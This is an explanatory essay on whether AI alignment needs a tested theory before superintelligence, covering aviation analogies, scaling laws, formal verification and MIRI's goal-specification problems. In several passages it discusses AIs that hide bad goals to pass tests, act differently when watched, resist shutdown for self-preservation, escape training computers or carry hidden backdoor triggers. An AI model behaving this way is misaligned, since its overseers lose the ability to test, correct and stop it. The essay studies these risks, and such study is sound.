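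Prediction is harder still in computer security than in bridge building, because a hostile program or its author might look for mistakes in the designer's work. *AI safety mindset* extends this concern to an AI that is smarter than its designers and may find ways of reaching its goals that they never imagined. A theory that correctly predicted an AI's usual behaviour would not be enough if the AI could search for the exceptions.

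### Why not learn from failures?

SpaceX did not need a perfect theory to launch its largest rocket in 2023. The rocket blew up, and as Zvi (2023) wrote in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, the company would repair the launch pad and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares demand theory because they think AI will not allow this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will be able to kill everyone or to stop anyone from correcting it.
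2. People can safely test only AIs that have not reached that point.
3. AIs beyond it will differ from the tested ones in ways that could undo their alignment.
4. If alignment fails beyond that point, nobody will be left to repair it.
5. Builders therefore have to get it right the first time, using a theory of how results from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones.
6. Nobody has such a theory.

Advocates of a halt conclude that nobody should build such an AI. Few critics dispute that the theory is missing. They mostly dispute how much power an AI would have, how much strong AIs would differ from weak ones, and whether the first failure would be final.

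Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap between testing and reality with the example of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You might first make him mock dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the real job, so his good conduct there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

A tester could instead try to fool a weaker AI into believing that it had the chance to take over. This works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. A stronger one would see real weapons or a real way to escape, perhaps one it had built itself. Someone with a good theory of AI minds could design the deception so that the weaker AI's thoughts closely matched the stronger one's, but nobody could confirm the match until the stronger one existed.

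Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, also expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving gave an example from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022 the team had a chatbot called Sparrow that answered factual questions and had learnt fairly well not to make racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it would readily write horrible racist poems. The team could see that the good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task, and could correct it. The example therefore supports the claim that behaviour can change in new conditions, but it is little evidence about whether the change would be fatal.

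Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone, and finds the book unclear about why there would be one. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help align the next. *Continuity assumptions* lists systems that might come in between, such as ones that are moderately strong but bad at planning a takeover, or that try to deceive people and do it badly. Such systems would give researchers more than one try. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* criticises the book for skipping from current models to strong superintelligence, and argues that the useful question is whether people and slightly weaker AIs can align the next one up. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the first human-level systems would face a problem much like ours, because they would only need to build a slightly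 more capable successor that people could still trust.

Gradual progress would also give people outside the laboratories time to react. Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will do little to respond as superintelligence approaches. In their book's fictional takeover, the AI's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's cyberattacks. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other visible disruptions could alarm the public well before that point and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks it would take another book to assess that claim.

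A series of small steps is not necessarily safe, though. At each step there is some chance that alignment worsens unnoticed, and an AI that has learnt to hide a bad goal may pass every later test and help to build its successor. Gradual progress gives researchers more data, but they still have to work out from it when the next step would be irreversible.

Kraus also questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could use cheaper AI systems to watch the strong ones, tighten security at laboratories and set rival AIs against each other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any scheme in which superintelligences police one another has the original problem, since people can test it only on weaker AIs and get one chance to make it work on superintelligences.

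The two sides may not be able to settle this disagreement by experiment in time. In an exchange about how hard alignment would be, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that the main worry was whether anyone could test it before the "mission-critical stage".

In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble solving alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. They don't claim that it is unusually deep as a scientific problem. Without retries, they think even three hundred years of theorising would very likely end in the wrong answer, because scientists tend to agree on false theories until the evidence forces them to change. This is an odd position for people who say a theory is necessary, because by their own account a theory nobody had tested on a real superintelligence would probably be wrong.

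### What the builders of aircraft knew

Aviation is a good test of how far engineers can get without a theory, because for much of its history people flew aircraft they did not understand.

Today an aircraft's designers can calculate a great deal before it leaves the ground. The slowest speed at which its wings can hold it up, for example, is

V = √(2W / ρSC)

where W is its weight, ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wings and C the largest lift coefficient, a number that engineers get from wind tunnels or computer simulation. A light aircraft weighing 1,100 kilograms, with 16 square metres of wing and a coefficient of 1.6, needs about 26 metres per second, or 94 kilometres an hour. Its test pilot knows this figure before take-off. Engineers also predict the loads on the structure, the fuel it will burn and the speed at which its wings might start to flutter.

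Engineers check these predictions by testing structures until they break. Regulators require a large airliner's wing to bear 150% of the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they snapped, at 154% of that load. A wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 147% in 2006, and Airbus had to strengthen it. The theory was accurate to within a few per cent, but the companies still did not rely on it alone.

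The pioneers of flight had much less knowledge to work from. Otto Lilienthal, who made some 2,000 glider flights, died after a crash in 1896. The Wright brothers used published tables of lift for their early gliders and got far less lift than they expected. In 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and made their own tables. They flew under power in December 1903. Mathematicians in Germany and Russia worked out the basic law of lift in the same decade, but Ludwig Prandtl's theory for calculating the lift and drag of a wing of finite length came only at the end of the First World War. By then several countries had flown thousands of aircraft in combat.

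LeCun was largely right that the aeroplane came before the theory of flight. The Wrights had no general theory of wings, but they could design from measurements on small model wings, which carried over well enough to full-sized ones, and they could try again after a hard landing.

Later engineers learnt that a good theory could still leave something out. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air within three months of each other in 1954. One had made about 1,300 flights and the other about 900, though de Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin more than 16,000 times without failure. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal tore, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. They found that de Havilland had put its test section under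 unusually high pressure before the fatigue test, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than it was in the aircraft the company sold.

Yudkowsky and Soares fear tests that mislead their own designers. The Comet shows how aviation survived such mistakes. Investigators had wreckage to study and a spare aircraft to test to destruction, and a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1958. Accidents and decades of such investigations did much to make the failure rates of modern airliners low.

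In a remark reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun predicted that AI would become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, and compared worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about "turbojet engine safety in 1920". The first turbojets ran in 1937, and engineers made them reliable by running them on test stands, where an engine could break apart without killing anyone.

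LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, returned to the comparison in Seoul in October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he argued developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

The usual answer is that people can refine a technology only if they survive its early failures. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* grants for the sake of argument that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem. Early steam engines sometimes exploded, and their builders improved the next ones. But with an AI much smarter than its makers, people might lose control before they had a chance to fix the "alignment bugs". If progress is gradual, as LeCun predicts, this objection fails, because people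 would meet the bugs one at a time in systems too weak to do much harm. So he and the advocates of a halt disagree mainly about how AI will develop, which the history of jet engines can't settle.

Space travel is closer to the problem that advocates of a halt describe, because engineers can neither recreate a whole mission on the ground nor go and repair a probe near Mars. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on accidents with spacecraft and reactors and ignores the many spacecraft and reactors that worked. Some worked on the first try. In 2012 NASA lowered its *Curiosity* rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket platform, a manoeuvre it could not rehearse in full on Earth. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt in 1969, although NASA's first six Ranger probes to the Moon had failed and a fire had killed three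 astronauts during a ground test.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes manage this, "when armed with a solid understanding of what they're doing". NASA's engineers could test rockets, parachutes and software separately and combine the results, because the same laws of motion hold in California and on Mars. They also knew the strength of Mars's gravity and had measured its atmosphere. An AI researcher would need to know what stays the same between a weak AI and a superintelligence, and so far nobody has found much that does.

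### What researchers could predict by 2026

The best candidates are scaling laws, which are formulas that forecast how well a model will do in training from its size and the amount of data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other letters are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the computing, it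 gives about 1.81. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-analysed the data and got somewhat different constants, so these figures are only illustrative, but loss does fall smoothly as weights and text increase.

OpenAI used a formula of this kind in 2023 to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Alchemists could not make predictions like this about something nobody had yet built.

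The predicted loss is an average, however. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next fragment of text rises from about 14% to 16%. An engineer cannot tell from this whether the model has learnt to find security flaws or to deceive people. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but it also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

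Simple arithmetic explains some of the surprises. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. A modest improvement in each step turns an almost useless model into a useful one. Someone who knew the steps and could measure them on smaller models might predict this, but they could not predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure, such as a new way of evading supervision.

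Scaling laws also leave out goals, so they cannot distinguish a model whose goal is to help its users from one whose goal is only to win their approval. Researchers can therefore make only part of one prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares would need, the one about abilities.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who is not campaigning for a halt, also calls much of the field's experimentation "alchemical". In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen points out that neural networks ought to be easier to predict than physical objects, because mathematics and code specify them completely. In practice the equations are not of much use, because the networks have too many weights and real training data are too messy. Researchers mostly start from an experiment that works and try variations on it, and they rarely set out to confirm a theoretical prediction.

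Researchers do know some regularities, such as that more computing usually improves performance and that models retrained on new data tend to forget the old. But Nguyen finds that most of these hold only in closely related settings. The same law of gravity describes falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit, whereas only a few theories in deep learning extend nearly as far beyond the conditions in which researchers found them. Because Nguyen is criticizing the field's scientific maturity rather than arguing about extinction, the criticism is useful evidence that campaigners are not the only ones who think the theory is missing.

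Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, plans to build mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce problems likely to arise only when an AI is more capable than the people supervising it. Irving told Reed that the AI companies plan to train good character into their models, have models help supervise one another, and monitor them closely. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from systems that are not superintelligent. He also points out that a company that trains a disappointingly weak model will notice and try again, while a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

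Resolution may aim for less than a complete proof of safety. It might show that one family of training methods overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not, which would give companies a reason to abandon the second. Such a result is much easier to reach than the mature science that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Even a negative result could be useful, because a fundamental obstacle would be an argument for slowing down. The models may leave out whatever turns out to matter in a real superintelligence. Irving hopes that AI itself will speed up the work by proposing conjectures, searching for counterexamples and checking proofs.

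There may not be much time. Prandtl's wing theory came about fifteen years after the Wrights' first flight, and Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, though he says it might take ten or twenty. He wants governments to start slowing AI development now.

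## Could mathematical proof be the standard?

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, so they can't establish how an AI more powerful than any yet built would behave. A mathematical proof can cover every case. For example, a one-line proof shows that the product of any two odd numbers is odd, though nobody has multiplied every pair. Some researchers want this certainty about advanced AI and would ban running a powerful system without a proof that it is safe.

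Engineers already use formal verification on some software and computer chips. It produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, given stated assumptions. For a small program, engineers can write down both the specification and the assumptions. The dispute over AI is mostly about whether anyone could write them down for a system that acts in the world at large.

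### The case for demanding proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, put forward the boldest version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful chips to run a program only if it carries a proof that it obeys safety rules agreed by society.

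AI could write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. This works because finding a proof may require an enormous search, while checking one is quick. One existing checker is only 300 lines long. People could accept a proof from an AI they distrusted, since a faulty proof would fail the check.

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software would not produce a molecule without proof that it was safe for people. The data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require proofs. They compare the system to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before selling a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

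They also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This is true of proofs that exist in principle, but a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, and the only proof that it is safe might be a list of cases too long for anyone to write. Engineers who fail to find a proof therefore can't conclude that there is a flaw, and even if there is one, an attacker might never find it.

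Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for a more flexible standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They use "guaranteed safe AI" for any system with a quantitative safety guarantee based on explicit assumptions. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an outright proof. They doubt that tests alone can provide such a guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who trains a model can also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that testers have practically no chance of finding.

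Not everyone who wants proof also wants a halt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, at least three of whom have backed a halt. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark all signed the 2023 letter from Tegmark's institute asking for a pause, and Bengio and Russell also signed its 2025 statement. Another author, Christian Szegedy, was working for Elon Musk's company xAI, which was racing to build advanced AI. The paper doesn't call for a halt, but its proposal would stop any developer who couldn't demonstrate a guarantee once their systems passed some threshold of risk or ability.

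### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a precise statement of what the AI must always or never do. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI would meet the specification if the world behaved as the model describes.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam 100 metres high. In the world model, rivers raise the water behind the dam by 0 to 3 metres an hour, and open gates lower it by 5. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 metres. The AI may operate the gates in any way while the water is at 95 metres or lower, but above that it has to open them for the next hour.

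The proof is short. If the water starts the hour at 95 metres or lower, it ends at 98 metres or lower. If it starts between 95 and 100 metres, the gates are open, so the water falls by at least 2 metres. In both cases the water ends the hour no higher than 100 metres, and the same reasoning applies to every later hour.

In symbols, proofs of this kind establish that

∀ s ∈ S, ∀ s′ ∈ m(s, π(s)): φ(s) ⇒ φ(s′)

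In words, from every state in the model, if the specification holds now, it will still hold after whatever the AI does next. If it holds at the start, it therefore always holds. Each symbol brings an assumption with it:

- S is the set of possible states, here the water levels. The proof assumes that these include everything relevant, so it doesn't cover a crack in the dam.
- π is the AI's policy, the rule that picks the action π(s) in state s. The proof assumes that the computer really runs this policy and that the gates work.
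- m gives all the states that could come next. The proof assumes that the real next state is one of them, which a storm that raised the water by 9 metres an hour would make false.
- φ is the specification. The proof assumes that it captures what people want, but this one would allow the AI to flood a town downstream.
- ∀ means "for all". The proof assumes that the verifier has covered every case without a mistake of its own.

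Dalrymple and colleagues' full definition allows for more uncertainty. The AI doesn't have access to the true state of the world, so its policy depends on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model can give a range of probabilities when the exact probability is unknown. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system passes if the score falls within a permitted range.

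Small errors in the model can add up. In a simple case from their paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof based on it holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, this lower bound is 99.6% after an hour but only about 35% after twelve days. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The system may be much safer than this, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but nobody could prove it from these figures.

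The authors also rank verifiers from 0, for those that provide no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for those that provide a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc tests rank 1, and automated attempts to trick the system rank 4 or 5. The authors think strong guarantees need a verifier ranked at least 8, which can calculate how much of the range of possible cases it has not yet covered.

### Proofs about aircraft

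Researchers have proved useful things about small, real neural networks. The ACAS Xu system advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had a table of the best advice for each situation, but they worried that the table, at more than two gigabytes, was too big for the computers certified for aircraft. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

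The designers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to rule this out. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. It then gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes in six layers between its inputs and outputs, with about 13,000 weights.

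Each node adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without that second step, the network would be a set of linear equations, which computers handle easily. The second step gives every node two cases, so 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that ordinary verification tools cannot handle this growth.

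Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, usually avoids most of these combinations. It looks for an input that would violate the property, and at first it lets nodes break the two-case rule. It then corrects those nodes one by one, and considers a node's two cases separately only if repeated corrections don't work. Doing this for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. If the search ends without finding such an input, none exists, apart from a small risk of rounding errors that the researchers reduced but could not rule out. They also gave eight simpler problems to Reluplex and five existing tools. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each, and no other tool solved more than three within four hours.

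The researchers then checked ten safety properties. One was that the network never advises the drone to carry on when the other aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards it. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours altogether.

Other searches did not end in a proof. The researchers tried to prove that a network never advises a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart in height, but ran out of time. Another search found a real error, an input for which a network contradicted the original table and would need retraining. A third found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the specification was at fault, because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

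Even the successful proofs cover only the advice given to aircraft. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following this advice will avoid colliding, which would also require a model of how aircraft fly. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on collisions to determine whether the aircraft would.

A specification such as "do not disempower humans" is much further from anything Reluplex could check. The aircraft rule is a short list of inequalities between numbers that go into a network and numbers that come out. None of the numbers in a language model measures human power, so a rule against disempowerment would have to cover what happens after people read or act on the model's output. The verifier would need a model of those people and their institutions, and a formula for how much power they have.

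Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. Roughly, an action is harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better one. To apply this to disempowerment, someone would have to assign a value to each outcome and choose the default. For example, whether voters who happily let an AI run the tax system have lost power depends on what they would otherwise have had. Intended goals are also hard to write down in general.

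Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but the size of the largest network they can handle depends on the property being proved. In 2022 an annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The tools only had to show that small changes to a particular image would not change its label. This is much easier than proving something about every image, because most nodes stay in the same case when the input barely changes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type of network VGG-16 is.

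DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. A verifier would have to consider every possible conversation to prove that the model never helps anyone make a biological weapon. Checking even simple properties of a network is an NP-complete problem, so in the worst case every known method takes exponentially longer as the network grows. Reluplex did well on ACAS Xu because the usual case is easier than the worst case, but it would be optimistic to count on that for a language model.

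### Machine-written proofs

Proofs about ordinary software used to take too much work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon take over this work, and it did. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof largely on its own in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun their own attempt in 2024 and expected it to take years.

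The following month, Anthropic and a company called Theorem moved on to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

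The seL4 proof, however, establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the new proofs establish that the libraries' test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Producing them would still have taken people an enormous amount of work.

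A proof that code cannot crash does not show what goals a trained network has. The program that runs a language model can be short, and programmers have run small models with under a thousand lines of code. The program loads the weights from a file, does the arithmetic and prints the result. Someone could prove that it never crashes, whatever numbers are in the file. That proof would hold both for a helpful model and for one that was secretly working against its users, because the two run on the same program and differ only in their weights.

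### Working round the network

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace a giant neural network with ordinary code and verify the code, since the advocates of proof don't expect to verify the network directly. They value neural networks for their ability to learn, but think ordinary code could use the results just as efficiently. An AI could write out what it has learnt as a program, or other AIs could extract it with interpretability tools. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the first method may require human-level AI, by which time it might be too late.

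The second method depends on interpretability, and nobody knows whether researchers could turn the knowledge in a leading model into readable code. If that knowledge consists of a million small pieces that don't follow from any simple rule, the extracted program might be almost as long and as hard to check as the weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues would be willing to leave the network opaque and check what it proposes. An action the AI suggests goes ahead only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification. In the reservoir example, the AI's reasons for opening a gate don't matter as long as the water stays below the top of the dam. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than the skill of playing it well. A model of the world might likewise be simpler than the mind of an AI that acts in it.

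This seems the more promising approach, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the AI wants. But a gatekeeper can only check the actions of an AI that already exists. If the AI could do harm before its first approved action, for instance by escaping from the computers used to train it, its makers would need a proof about those computers before training began. Advocates of a halt would have to demand that proof too, because they are concerned with what people may build as well as what they may release.

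All of the AI's output must also pass through the gatekeeper. A company that lets customers chat freely with its AI doesn't meet this requirement, and a rival that never installs a gatekeeper can sell a faster and more useful product. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into the chips, which would require control over the factories that make powerful hardware.

### The world outside the proof

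The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove a real artificial general intelligence safe. In remarks quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Some critics go further and say that no proof could be enough.

New physics is probably not the main problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions an AI would normally meet, and that the specification could require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

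Attackers have used physical weaknesses in hardware against formally verified systems. For example, if a program reads the same row of memory often enough, the electrical disturbance can change data in the next row. The systems' proofs were logically correct, but they assumed that memory keeps whatever a program stores in it.

People are harder to model than computer memory. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could contain a set of possible human responses instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them. This cautious approach may rule out too much. If the set includes the possibility that someone reacts to a weather forecast by starting a war, the AI could never prove that issuing a forecast is safe. Someone would have to decide which responses to leave out, and a persuasive AI might then lead people to respond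 in those ways.

The paper gives several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Engineers can include their uncertainty in the model and watch for signs that it is wrong. When they see one, a simpler backup system can take over, as it would have to in a self-driving car, which can't just switch off on a motorway. They can also approve an AI for a short period and verify it again before it continues.

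They also argue that an AI could take over only by making complicated plans that work, and that if such plans are possible, accurate models of the world must be possible too. But a verifier needs a better model than an attacker does, because it has to rule out every plan that might work rather than find one that does. The AI's own model may also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can read.

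Supporters of mathematical proof also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps regulators, who can challenge a written assumption more easily than an engineer's intuition. But the assumption may still be false, and a certificate labelled "proof" might discourage people from checking it.

Specifications raise a similar difficulty. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find one that the specification allows but its writers would have forbidden, such as flooding the town below the dam. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches also have to define what the AI should do, and that AI could help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict.

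They would start with narrower rules. Engineers might prove that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They might also prove that an AI chip works only in a permitted place, stops on a set date or obeys a remote off switch. Engineers could prove all of these without knowing how to specify human welfare.

Proofs about chips would be more useful for enforcing a halt than for ending one. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the United States and China would each want to know that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries that distrust each other can both check a proof. The researchers compare this with the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. The countries would still need a way to confirm that the chips in a data centre were the ones the proof covered.

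### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research. David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would persuade other countries to let powerful AI operate only through gatekeepers.

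ARIA changed the plan because AI was improving so quickly. It cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million for this work to software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

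ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its organisers had thought the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but had turned out to be wrong. A guarantee for AI that people use through a gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can download a similar model and run it without the gatekeeper.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, has succeeded him as director, and he remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with computer security, rather than to win agreement on how all powerful AI should operate. Without governments to enforce it, a standard of proof gave developers no reason to wait until the mathematics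 was ready.

The agency has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further call for proposals, due at the end of October 2026, which offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to verify security-critical software. The programme ends in late 2027.

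## What would it take to specify an AI's goals and check them?

A gatekeeper that uses formal verification can check an AI's actions without anyone knowing the AI's goals, but MIRI's researchers have mostly wanted to know what those goals are. They think builders should be able to choose a goal, state it precisely and confirm that the finished system has that goal and no other. They use two deliberately trivial tasks, making diamonds and copying a strawberry, to show how far anyone is from being able to do this.

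### An AI that makes diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as it could. The designer only has to supply the program, and may assume a computer far larger than any that could exist, so the AI never runs short of time or memory.

Nobody should want to run it. A human body is about 18% carbon by weight, and an AI with no other goal would have a use for it. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is easy to define. Under the definition in *Diamond maximizer*, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while covalent bonds join it to exactly four other carbon atoms. The AI's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

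U = Σᵢ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the time that carbon atom i spends as part of a diamond, measured by a clock travelling with the atom, and the sum covers every carbon atom in the history of the universe. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so it adds about 10²² atom-years to the sum for each year it exists.

An AI told to make people happy might go wrong because happiness is hard to define. The diamond formula doesn't depend on anyone's feelings or opinions, so if the problem is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the whole explanation.

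The problem is hard partly because the AI's computer is in the same universe as the diamonds. The AI has to understand that damage to the computer would end its work, and that any helper it builds should pursue diamonds too. Yudkowsky therefore offered an easier version, in which the computer is outside the universe and nothing in the universe tries to predict what the AI will do. He considered that version unsolved as well.

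The remaining problem, ontology identification, is to find carbon in whatever model of the world the AI develops. Suppose the designers write the goal for a model whose basic objects are atoms, each labeled with its element. The AI then studies physics and adopts a better model made of quantum fields, which have no such labels. Its goal now refers to things that its model doesn't contain. A chemist could translate the goal into the new model, but the designers need a rule that translates it correctly into theories they have never heard of.

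A solution would show that somebody can state a goal about the physical world that keeps its meaning as an AI learns. But the formula would be written for a computer that cannot be built, and it would not show how to give the same goal to a neural network. As in Yudkowsky's cannonball example, failure on the simple problem is more informative than success would be.

### Two strawberries on a plate

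The strawberry problem also requires the AI to stop. As Soares describes it in *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

Each part of the task tests something different. Nobody can yet copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that does it must be very capable. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its builders have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it accepts limits and correction from people and lets them shut it down.

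Getting an AI to stop is hard. An AI that is 99% sure the strawberries match could still build a better microscope to check, or guard the plate against anyone who might knock it over. It could do neither after a shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid one. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky puts the general point as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself.

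Advocates of a halt treat such failures as decisive because any task worth giving to a superintelligence would be harder. Curing a disease is harder to define than copying a strawberry, and it gives the AI many more reasons to keep acting. Soares thinks that working out how to make an advanced AI pursue a chosen goal is harder than choosing the goal. Builders who can't get an AI to copy a strawberry and then stop are a long way from doing either.

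Failing the strawberry test shows that builders lack precise control over an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that every AI they could build would be dangerous. An AI with excellent values might fail too. About two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them and was able to help would not stop after making two strawberries. Parents can't raise a child who wants two matching strawberries and nothing else, yet most children grow up safe to live with. One researcher who replied to Soares doubted that corrigibility was defined well enough to aim for, and proposed that an AI should learn its user's preferences directly, an approach MIRI considers harder.

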